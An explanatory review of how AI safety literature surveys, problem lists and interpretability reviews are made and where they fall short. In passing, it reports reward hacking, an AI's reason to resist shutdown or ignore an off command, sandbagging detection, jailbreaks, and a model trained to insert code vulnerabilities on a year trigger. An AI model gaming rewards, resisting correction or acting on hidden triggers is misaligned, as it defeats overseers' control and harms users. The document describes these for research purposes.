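# Literature reviews, surveys and field maps of technical AI safety

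## What an overview of AI safety research is and how one is made

Technical AI safety is research on how to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious unintended harm. Researchers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, examine neural networks to learn what they compute, test new models for hazardous abilities, and look for ways to supervise systems whose work humans struggle to check. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal without doing what its designers wanted.

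The field has since grown too large for one person to read everything. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* started from about 3,300 candidate links, most of them to a single year's work, and sorted about 800 into some 70 research agendas. A research agenda is a line of work with a shared aim or method, often spanning several papers and groups. Because there is so much to read, outsiders, newcomers and funders learn about the field mostly through overviews. An overview is any document or tool that summarises a field, such as a survey, review, list, map, directory or wiki.

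Overviews are even more necessary because AI safety research is spread across many kinds of publication. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that the field has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, and that the newest work often appears in blog posts or preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. According to the forum post *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey regarded the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research, as their primary platform for sharing it. Librarians call work outside journals and conferences grey literature. In AI safety it includes forum posts, laboratory blogs and system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards, at 60 pages each, now contain a large amount of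 the company's public safety work. The reference list of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for example, includes a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum, several arXiv preprints, posts from two company and laboratory blogs, and an entry from one forum user's page of short notes.

Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) write in *Researching Alignment Research* that researchers spread their ideas over many media because it is fast, which makes the field opaque to young researchers trying to enter it.

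### The kinds of overview

Health librarians have thought longest about how reviews differ. Grant and Booth (2009), in *A typology of reviews*, compared 14 types by how reviewers search for literature, appraise its quality, synthesise it and analyse it. Few of the types had explicit methods, and many overlapped. Sutton, Clowes, Preston and colleagues (2019), in *Meeting the review family*, still found uncertainty about how to define every type except the traditional systematic review. The terms below are no more clearly defined in AI safety, and a single document can fit two of them.

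In a narrative review, reviewers choose and arrange the literature by their own judgement, without a fixed search protocol. The search need not be systematic or comprehensive, according to a library guide from St. Catherine University. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is a long narrative review organised around four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. In a systematic review, reviewers fix their questions, searches and inclusion rules in advance and report them so that others can repeat the work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), for example, gives the search strings used on two indexing databases and the rules used to cut 2,783 papers to 383.

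Bibliometrics studies a field by counting and linking its papers, authors and citations, and a bibliometric map is a picture of the results. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, used citation links to locate research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, and warned that these three areas do not cover the whole field.

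Practitioners also write annual lists of agendas, which sort a year's output by line of work and often add names, funders and critiques. A panel report is a text negotiated by invited experts. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), three lead writers and their colleagues sent a draft to a steering committee of 14 and to all the participants of a conference, then revised it over several rounds of comment. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. A directory has one entry per organisation, course or funder and helps readers find whom to contact. A wiki is a set of linked pages that many people can edit and that has no final version.

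### Eight steps and their errors

Compilers do much the same work for every kind of overview. They set a rule for what to include, collect candidate works, filter them, classify and summarise those that remain, have the summaries checked, publish the overview, and revise it. Errors can enter at every step, as two invented works will illustrate.

Suppose that in March 2025 an independent researcher posts "Playing dumb on purpose" on the Alignment Forum. The post describes a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to detect when the model deliberately fails a test. The researcher never turns the post into a paper. A few weeks earlier, a university group presented "Robust Detection of Strategic Underperformance in Machine Learning Models" at AAAI, a large AI conference, and posted a preprint on arXiv. The abstract says that developers need such detection to deploy models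 safely, but it doesn't use the phrase "AI safety".

A scope rule states what an overview counts as part of the field and what it leaves out. Arb Research includes technical work intended to keep future AI systems from having large unintended effects, and excludes misuse, policy and several neighbouring topics. Both invented works qualify. Roytburg and Miller instead selected by venue, including 12 conferences and leaving out arXiv. They reasoned that preprints have not passed peer review, that the same paper might be counted twice, and that searching the whole server would distort a study of who works with whom. A rule like theirs excludes the forum post regardless of its content. That is defensible for a study of co-authorship, but a reader would be wrong to take the conferences for the whole field.

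Compilers miss sources at the collection stage. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, for records that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage of a system's life, such as "model" or "train". Rerunning that search today would retrieve the conference paper by its title alone, provided the databases index its proceedings. No search terms would retrieve the post, because neither database covers the forum, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the omission of such forums as a limitation of their review. Arb Research's compilers take every post on the Alignment Forum, including "Playing dumb on purpose". From arXiv they take papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus everything by about 120 known researchers. The university group's paper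 meets neither criterion, so it enters the list only if someone comes across it on a conference page or in another person's collection of links.

Missing papers can also be mistaken for a real trend. Kirchner and his colleagues started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020, added to it cautiously by hand, and were surprised that the number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to be declining. Suspecting a problem with their data, they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from papers that alignment researchers merely cite, and ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section. Once they added every paper that scored above 75%, the data showed rapid growth instead.

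The next step is filtering, where the typical mistake is to discard relevant work. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and used a language model to screen the rest, which left 6,442. Arb Research also tried a language model as a first filter, found that it systematically omitted relevant work, and then reviewed a more loosely filtered set by hand. Rules written by people can also exclude relevant work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. The invented conference paper passes this rule because of one sentence in its abstract, but the same experiment presented as a way to get more accurate test scores would have been excluded.

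Next the compilers sort what is left into a taxonomy, a set of categories that usually forms a tree. The forum post belongs under tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and also under interpretability, because its method reads a model's internals. Arb Research lets one item appear in several categories. If the categories were exclusive, the compilers would have to choose one, and a reader who looked only under the other would conclude that nobody had tried the idea. Automatic sorting can also misplace papers. Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper "pure" safety when all its matching keywords came from their safety list and "mixed" when any came from their ethics list, so a single stray word from the ethics list could move the conference paper from "pure" to "mixed".

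Then someone has to summarize each work's findings in a line or two, and may get them wrong. The best figures on how often this happens come from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 references against their sources. It found that 16.9% of the claims misstated the source and that 8.0% misrepresented it seriously, with no improvement since the 1980s. A small error might be to report 42 abscesses in 40 patients as 42 patients. Most of the studies looked at original research articles and few at reviews, so the rate for AI safety overviews could be higher or lower. There is reason for concern, though, because Arb Research's compilers spent about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost everything they cover.

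Outside reviewers catch some of this. Arb Research asked ten friends in the field to read its draft, then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. But after publication, a reader from AE Studio, one of the groups on the list, reported that all three works listed under the group's name had invented titles attached to genuine links, and that the critique cited against it did not exist. The reader suspected that a language model had invented the titles and the critique. Panels check more heavily, but when they aim for broad consensus, as the Singapore writers did, they may leave out a claim that divides the experts, however strong the evidence for it.

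Publication adds delay. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search on 1 November 2023 for a review dated 2025, so neither invented work could have appeared in it. Some compilers respond by promising a living document, an overview that they keep revising, as Ji and colleagues did on the first page of their survey. But revision makes editions hard to compare. The Singapore report gained a fourth main category, societal resilience, between 2025 and 2026. Arb Research's list grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, although its compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. Most of the increase must therefore come from their looking harder, which they mention themselves.

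### Describing and prescribing

An overview can describe what researchers work on or argue for what they should work on. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a forum post by Kirchner and his colleagues about their study, takes the first approach. They used software to group articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, which produced five clusters, and only then skimmed the contents to name them. They contrasted this with more prescriptive overviews by individual researchers and suggested that funders compare the two, since a topic that is prominent in an expert's overview but rare in the data may be neglected.

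The method is less neutral than the post's title suggests, a limitation acknowledged in its footnotes. Forum posts and arXiv papers differ in format, which affects how they are grouped. Some topics may have no public documents because researchers consider the information hazardous. Counting articles also gives more weight to questions that are easy to write about.

A reader of one expert landscape, Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021), asked in a comment how researchers and money were currently divided among the approaches, and what the ideal division would be. Answering the first question requires a good enough count. Answering the second also requires a view about which dangers are greatest and which methods can work, and the reader expected a lot of disagreement about that.

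Many overviews both describe the field and recommend changes to it, but the description may not be enough to justify the recommendation. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links in their network joined people from the same camp, safety or ethics, and they recommend shared research programmes and venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) placed 59 of 3,555 papers in a category they call critical bridging and argue for more such work. Neither number shows that the separation does harm. It could equally reflect a sensible division of labour, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that separate communities may be worth preserving.

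A recommendation can also originate earlier, in the rule that sets a review's scope. The same two researchers conclude in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the field covers far more than existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and they call for a broader conception of it. Their largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers. Their search terms included "robust", which was likely to bring in many such papers, so some of the breadth they report comes from the choice of search terms.

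Other overviews openly recommend what work should be done. The Singapore report has "priorities" in its title and is meant to complement the *International AI Safety Report*, produced by another expert panel, by focusing on a research agenda. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) combines a structured literature review with a list of unresolved problems and the actors best placed to work on each.

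### Chronology

| Year | Overviews |
|---|---|
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| 2021 | *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* |
| 2022 | CSET; *Researching Alignment Research* |
| 2023 | Ji and colleagues; first annual review by Arb Research |
| 2025 | *International AI Safety Report*; first Singapore Consensus; *AI Safety for Everyone*; third annual review by Arb Research; Roytburg and Miller |
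| 2026 | *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*; *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |

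## Broad academic surveys and lists of open problems

Academic experts have written two kinds of broad overview of AI safety: surveys of existing research, and lists of open problems meant to recruit people to work on them. Both are usually narrative reviews, and they overlap, since anyone who lists open problems has to review earlier work to show where it stops. But a long section in a survey usually means that a lot of work exists on its topic, while a problem list may include a topic because hardly anyone has worked on it.

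### Problem lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set the pattern for later problem lists. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wrote for other machine learning researchers. They thought the focus on superintelligent machines in public discussion of AI accidents encouraged needless speculation, so they chose five problems that researchers could already study by experiment.

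They illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess with something it can't see through (reward hacking). It can't ask people about every stray object before throwing it away, so it has to act well on limited guidance (scalable oversight). While learning, it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and it should notice that habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

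The section on side effects shows how a worry can be turned into a research problem. One remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, by subtracting from its reward the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the room, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. But then the robot would resist every change, including those that people make. A better baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. Even that can go wrong, because a robot carrying a heavy box could cause harm by suddenly doing nothing.

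Another idea is to penalise the robot's potential influence. One measure of this is empowerment, the maximum information that an agent's actions could carry about the future state of its environment. But a robot that can only choose whether to press a button has just one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million houses. Amodei and colleagues offered only partial solutions like these, but they proposed experiments for each of the five problems. For distributional shift, one proposal was to get a speech recogniser trained on a standard dataset to estimate accurately how confident it should be on noisy or accented speech.

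Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the original. The paper was again aimed mainly at technical researchers, and gave a motivation and research directions for each problem. It focused on problems that get worse as systems become more capable, or that seemed likely to become harder during the decade. It grouped them under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The last of these means using machine learning against wider hazards such as cyberattacks.

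The rise of large pretrained models gave Hendrycks and colleagues new problems to propose. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had learned arithmetic without being explicitly taught it, so they suggested that large research groups scan their models for unexpected abilities. They also proposed planting hidden functions in models to test whether detection methods could find them. Other ideas were much further from existing work, such as building a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad, as a step towards one that could help people find mistakes in their own values.

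Later writers have treated both lists as surveys. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 problems with real cases and looks for aspects of the cases that the framework does not cover. It describes the 2016 paper as a survey of 170 papers, but 170 is the length of the reference list, which includes open letters, an invited talk and a video of an exploit in the game *Super Mario World*. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two lists and observes that the later one takes a wider view of safety. It calls the later list a "survey of the AI safety landscape", although Hendrycks and colleagues call it non-exhaustive.

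Whether a paper is labeled a survey or a list of open problems affects how readers interpret what it leaves out. Amodei and colleagues set aside transparency (the study of what complicated systems are doing), privacy, fairness, security, misuse and policy, though they called research on these topics urgent and promising. Someone who took their list for a survey might conclude that the topics were minor or that nobody was working on them.

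*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger problem list, with 18 challenges and 214 numbered research questions in a main text of about 100 pages. Its 42 authors, most of whom worked at universities, include a first author, 14 major contributors and 16 advisers. It appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* after review on a public website.

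Anwar and colleagues describe their work as a call to action. They wrote mainly for junior researchers and newcomers to the area, and made each question roughly the size of a dissertation. They also wanted to rebut the belief that useful research on language models now takes more resources than universities have. They included only challenges that were fairly undisputed, ready for research and relevant to current or forthcoming language models, and said they were not trying to survey any area comprehensively.

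One of their questions is whether it is possible to build a model that cannot be jailbroken. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Anwar and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Petrov, Torr and Bibi that a relatively small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can approximate any continuous function if it receives a suitable prompt. If real models had this property, safety training could not rule out every jailbreak. But the proof relies on specially constructed weights and unrealistically long prompts. Nobody had shown that ordinary training produces such a model, or established whether a model's existing knowledge would make shorter prompts sufficient, so these questions could be a thesis topic.

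### Surveys

Everitt, Lea and Hutter, all at the Australian National University, wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) for new researchers and for AI researchers who wanted to know what the safety community was considering. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of tasks. The review covers about 210 references in about 20 pages. The authors began with research agendas that other organisations had published and looked for problems that recurred under different names. For three institutions without a published agenda, they inferred one from recent publications.

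One recurring problem was corrigibility, or whether an AI system will cooperate when people try to correct it or switch it off. A system with almost any goal has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Everitt and colleagues describe several responses:

- Designers can adjust the system's reward so that it is indifferent to being switched off.
- They can build a system that plans as if nobody will ever switch it off, so that it has no reason to prevent this.
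- They can make the system uncertain about its own goals. If a person then reaches for the switch, the system takes this as evidence that being off is better.

Under the last approach, the system may ignore the command if the person is likely to be making a mistake. Everitt and colleagues cite one paper that treats this as a desirable feature and another that treats it as a fault. A survey is well suited to reporting such a dispute, because a newcomer who found only one of the papers might not know about the disagreement.

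Ji and colleagues had far more to cover when they published the first version of their survey in 2023. The main text of the third version is 55 pages long. The 24 authors, most of them at Peking University, wanted the survey to be comprehensive but accessible to beginners, and they added a website with tutorials and collections of papers.

Ji and colleagues' treatment of reward hacking shows how much had changed since 2016. Amodei and colleagues had found little earlier work on the problem and called their own suggestions preliminary. Ji and colleagues could cite an agent that collected bonus items in a boat-racing game instead of racing, a formal definition of when a reward can be hacked, and a finding that more capable agents exploit badly specified rewards more. They also distinguished reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though the reward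 was correct. In CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin, researchers moved the coin from the end of the level after training, and the agent often ignored it and still ran to the end.

Ji and colleagues have kept revising the survey, as they promised. Their third version is dated 3 January 2024. Anwar and colleagues date the survey to 2023, and a more recent survey dates it to 2025. Anyone who relies on a particular claim in Ji and colleagues' survey should therefore note the version.

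The table compares the five works.

| Work | Authors | Main text | Contents | An omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 6, from companies and universities | 9 sections | 5 problems | Privacy and fairness |
| Everitt and colleagues | 3, from one university | About 20 pages | 7 common problems and 5 less-studied ones | Harms specific to narrow AI systems |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 4, from companies and a university | About 13 pages | 4 problems | AI policy |
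| Ji and colleagues | 24, mostly from one university | About 55 pages | 4 areas of research | Misuse, which they place outside alignment |
| Anwar and colleagues | 42, mostly from universities | About 100 pages | 18 challenges, 214 questions | AI systems not based on language models |

### The case for and against expert selection

The main argument for letting experts choose is that they can judge quality, as Anwar and colleagues did with the theorem about prompts. A search can find the paper, but only someone who understands the proof can tell that its assumptions are unrealistic. Experts can also recognise the same idea under different names. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wrote about "corrigibility" and "error-tolerant design", while DeepMind studied a closely related problem as "safe interruptibility". A database search for any one of these phrases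 could miss work that uses the others.

Experts can also include ideas that nobody has formally published. Amodei and colleagues describe a "reward autoencoder", a method to encourage a system to act so that an observer can easily infer its goal, and thank a colleague for suggesting it. Everitt and colleagues cite a private communication from Eric Drexler, who argued that an AGI need not be an agent with goals of its own. They also discuss several blog posts by Paul Christiano. In a young field, such ideas can matter as much as the published papers, and a review restricted to journals and conferences would have missed them.

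The main argument against expert selection is that readers can't check it. Amodei and colleagues don't describe a search, nor do Everitt and colleagues. The table of contents in Ji and colleagues' survey lists no section on how they chose their literature. If a paper is missing from one of these works, readers can't tell whether the authors thought it was poor, thought it was irrelevant or had never heard of it.

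The experts' verdicts can be equally hard to check. Everitt and colleagues write that functional decision theory, a proposal for how agents should make choices, "appears to avoid all known weaknesses" of two established theories. Their only source for this is the paper in which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed the theory. The verdict may be right, but a newcomer can't tell from the survey whether anyone besides the theory's proponents agrees.

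Critics also worry that experts favour their own work, and there is some evidence for this. Of the about 210 references in the survey by Everitt and colleagues, 14, including the survey itself, were written or co-written by at least one of its three authors. They also put their own university on a short list of prominent AGI safety institutions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite at least nine papers led by Hendrycks, out of more than 200 references. Petrov and Torr, who helped prove the theorem about prompts, are among the 42 authors who discuss it.

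These figures are weak evidence of bias. People who write surveys have usually worked on the subject, so even a neutral compiler would cite their work often, and nobody has estimated how often. Anwar and colleagues were also frank about the weaknesses of their co-authors' theorem. A stronger test would give the same brief to several groups of experts who had not worked together and compare their choices.

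The existing lists agree on a good deal, but they aren't independent enough to serve as that test. Two people worked on both the 2016 and the 2021 lists. Everitt and colleagues derived their common problems from a set of agendas that included the 2016 list. David Krueger, the last author named on the 2024 list, gave feedback on the 2016 one, and Hendrycks gave feedback on the 2024 one. So the appearance of robustness to unfamiliar conditions in one list after another is weaker evidence of its importance than it would be if the lists were independent.

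Authors' interests can also affect the choice of problems in ways that citation counts don't reveal. Anwar and colleagues criticise the research agendas of leading AI companies for lacking diversity and concentrating on directions that each company favours, and contrast this with their own diverse group of academics. But academics have interests too, and this group set out to show that universities can contribute and chose questions sized for a doctoral student. A problem that only a company could study, because it requires access to an unreleased model or a very large amount of computing power, would fit such a list poorly even if it were more important.

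Having more authors should reduce the influence of any one person's preferences, but it may also make contested ideas harder to include. Anwar and colleagues left out speculative challenges and referred readers elsewhere for them. They also left out attempts to build systems whose safety can be proved, and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is to be an agent. Everitt and two colleagues included several problems that they admitted might seem esoteric. They argued that the biggest safety problem might be one that nobody had thought of yet.

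### Surveys of 2025 and 2026

Experts have continued to write broad surveys. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list four: the one by Ji and colleagues, two from 2025 by groups led by Shen and Kayabay, and one from 2026 by a group led by Sun. They say all four concentrate on objectives, training methods and governance. Some recent work, such as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, combines a survey with a list of open problems. That paper's structured literature review partly answers the complaint that readers can't check how experts make their selections.

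In August 2026, Cai and colleagues, a group of nine mostly at Australian institutions, brought together research that applies game theory to alignment, which they found scattered across several communities. Their survey is narrower than the many broad ones available because it covers part of the field from a single theoretical viewpoint. It concentrates on post-training, the stage at which developers adapt an already trained model to human preferences.

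In a common form of post-training, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a second model to give each answer a score that reflects these choices. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. This works badly if preferences are circular. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can represent their preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

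The game-theoretic approach does without scores. Let P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) be the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ when the prompt is x. Two versions of the model answer the same prompts, and each tries to give the answer that people prefer. In the simplest form of the game, researchers look for a model π* such that, for every rival model π,

E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)] ≥ ½,

where y is an answer from π*, y′ is an answer from π, and E is the average over prompts and answers. In other words, no rival wins more than half of the comparisons against π*. If preferences run in a circle as in rock-paper-scissors, π* gives each of the three answers a third of the time. In practice, researchers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which changes the exact guarantee. They can also measure how far a given model is from the equilibrium, and so how much a rival could exploit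 it.

Cai and colleagues interpret π* as the aligned model. This is a narrow notion of alignment because it depends entirely on the quality of the comparisons. Ji and colleagues list several reasons why human feedback can be unreliable: annotators have cultural biases, some may give false answers on purpose, and some tasks are too hard for people to evaluate. A model that persuades people to prefer a wrong answer still wins the comparison. Cai and colleagues say they do not claim that game theory solves alignment in general, and they include non-game-theoretic methods for comparison.

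A survey written from a single viewpoint can show connections that a broad survey would miss. Cai and colleagues can discuss training a model against simulated attackers together with resolving conflicts between groups of users, because researchers can model both as games. But work that doesn't fit the viewpoint gets little attention. Their three main challenges are differences in people's preferences, conflicts between levels of alignment, and changes over time. Research on what happens inside a model doesn't fit naturally under any of these.

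Their account of earlier surveys is also selective. It includes Ji and colleagues but not Everitt, Hendrycks or Anwar and their co-authors. A student using it as a guide to further reading would find several surveys of existing alignment methods, but not the 214 research questions.

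## Reviews of single subfields: interpretability and learning from human preferences

Broad surveys cover interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, in one of several chapters. A review of a single subfield has room to compare methods in detail, define shared terms and collect disappointing results.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) compares versions of activation patching, an experiment for finding which part of a language model produces a behaviour. Researchers run the model on a prompt about the Colosseum in Rome and save its activations, the numbers its internal parts compute. Then they run it on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in Paris with one of the saved activations swapped in. If the prediction changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation was sufficient to set the location. They can also put an activation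 from the Paris run into the Rome run to test whether the activation it replaces was necessary for predicting "Rome".

These tests can give different results. Suppose either of two components can supply the location on its own. Restoring one brings back "Rome", but disrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. If the model instead needs both components, disrupting either breaks the prediction, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. Someone who knew only one version of the test could easily miss part of the mechanism.

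*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) collects several disappointing results. One study found that removing most of a network's connections did not make its neurons easier to interpret. Another found that real images could help people predict a neuron's responses better than images synthesised to excite that neuron. A newcomer who read only papers about successful methods might spend months rediscovering these results.

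### Four reviews of interpretability

Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the inner parts of neural networks. They sorted methods by which part they help explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations) and by whether researchers apply them during or after training. They also listed hazards for several of these parts, such as neurons that respond to unrelated things. They called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive", arguing that too many papers presented only their best examples or treated a plausible explanation as a conclusion, and that few produced tools engineers could use.

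Bereska and Gavves reviewed a narrower subject, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes from its internal parts. They began with the hypotheses the research depends on, such as the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) organised much of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* around three steps of reverse engineering: taking the network apart, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, put the review together for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cover methods up to mid-2026 and ask whether understanding models makes them safer.

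| Review | Subject | Organising idea | Main priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | Inner parts of neural networks | Part of the network explained | Debugging, adversarial tests, benchmarks |
| Bereska and Gavves | Mechanistic interpretability and safety | Core hypotheses, then methods | Clearer concepts, standards, larger models |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Unsolved problems in mechanistic interpretability | Steps of reverse engineering, then applications | Better methods and stronger theory |
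| Barez and colleagues | Mechanistic interpretability of transformers | Shared technical ideas, then research orientations | Evaluation methods, safety benchmarks |

The reviewers disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Bereska and Gavves say it aims at a complete account of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Sharkey and colleagues use a more practical standard, under which someone understands a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal. Barez and colleagues require researchers to examine a model's internals and intervene on them, so that they can make causal claims.

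Which methods count as mechanistic depends on the definition. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a probe isn't mechanistic until researchers use the direction it finds to change the model's behaviour. Even then, Barez and colleagues point out, changing a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying exactly what produces it.

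The reviews draw on partly different literatures. Of the first 51 references in Räuker and colleagues' alphabetical list (Abid to Casper), 11 also appear in Bereska and Gavves. This sample is small and comes from one end of the alphabet, and two of the 11 are papers led by Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the earlier Räuker survey. Much of the difference comes from scope, since Räuker and colleagues also cover subjects such as continual learning, in which a network learns new tasks without forgetting old ones.

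The later reviews also differ in which predecessors they discuss. Sharkey and colleagues name nine recent reviews, and Barez and colleagues name eight surveys they build on. Only three works, including one by Bereska and Gavves, are on both lists. Barez and colleagues do not list the review by Sharkey and colleagues, although Stella Biderman and Mor Geva worked on both reviews.

### Sparse autoencoders

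A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to one recognisable concept, even where a single neuron responds to several, such as cats and cars.

Let x be a list of activations from the model. The autoencoder computes

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x′ = W_dec h,

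where h records how strongly each dictionary entry is active, x′ is the reconstruction of x, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc, W_dec and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns by minimising

‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in the dictionary. A larger α therefore tends to produce shorter but less accurate descriptions of the model's activations.

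Räuker and colleagues discuss disentanglement, which means arranging a network's representations so that each neuron corresponds to one concept. They report a proof that no unsupervised method can achieve this without assumptions about both the model and the data. They don't name sparse autoencoders, which have a related goal but became popular for studying language models only after the survey.

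Two years later, Bereska and Gavves were much more favourable. They wrote that sparse autoencoders stood out for their simplicity, worked on state-of-the-art models and could detect features relevant to safety. They cited theoretical work showing that autoencoders can recover the true features when the features are never negative and are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. They also called it "critical" to scale the method to the most advanced models.

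The recovery results don't contradict the impossibility proof, because sparsity is the kind of assumption that the proof shows to be necessary. But it matters a great deal whether the assumption holds in real language models. Bereska and Gavves cite the paper containing the proof, by Locatello and colleagues, only as an example of the vocabulary that mainstream researchers use. They mention that the recovery results assume sparsity, but not that every unsupervised method provably needs some assumption of this kind.

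Sharkey and colleagues still described the wider family of methods, sparse dictionary learning, as a leading approach in January 2025, but they listed eight limitations. One is that the methods don't reconstruct a model's activations accurately enough. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million dictionary entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A much bigger and sparser dictionary can reduce the error, but at the extreme it would explain nothing because each piece of data would have its own entry.

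Another limitation is that the dictionary's contents depend on the training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally had no good entry for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on text in a chat format did. This counts against researchers' hope that the method would find a network's fundamental units, since those shouldn't depend on the choice of text. Sharkey and colleagues also questioned whether sparse descriptions are easier to interpret.

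Both reviews cite a 2024 study by Makelov, Lange and Nanda. Bereska and Gavves cite it as a demonstration that sparse autoencoders are viable, because it compared them with features that researchers had found using labelled data. Sharkey and colleagues report that using the autoencoders' reconstructions reduced the performance of GPT-2 small, an early language model, by 10% or 40%, depending on the training text. A reader of only one review would get a misleading impression of how well the method works.

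In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. Their progress update, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, reported that ordinary linear probes, which need less compute, did better than probes that used the autoencoders' dictionary entries. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others.

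This result changed the argument more than another measurement of reconstruction error would have, because it compared sparse autoencoders with an alternative. An imperfect tool can still be worth using if nothing else does the job, but here probes were simpler and did it better. The test favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study led by Anthropic, three of four teams found a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools they used.

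The DeepMind researchers moved towards what they call pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools to specific safety problems without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the website for Arb Research's annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

Barez and colleagues discuss failures of sparse autoencoders, including dictionary entries that never activate, entries that duplicate one another, and dictionaries that change when researchers retrain them from a different random starting point. They compare the method with older techniques such as principal component analysis. They also ask whether people could do each safety task just as well without interpretability, and call the assumption that understanding leads to safer systems "largely untested".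 Even so, they describe sparse autoencoders as a key tool for automating research, because no person could inspect millions of features by hand.

One of their examples shows why a successful detector may not be enough. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but they offered no way to remove the behaviour.

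### Learning from human preferences

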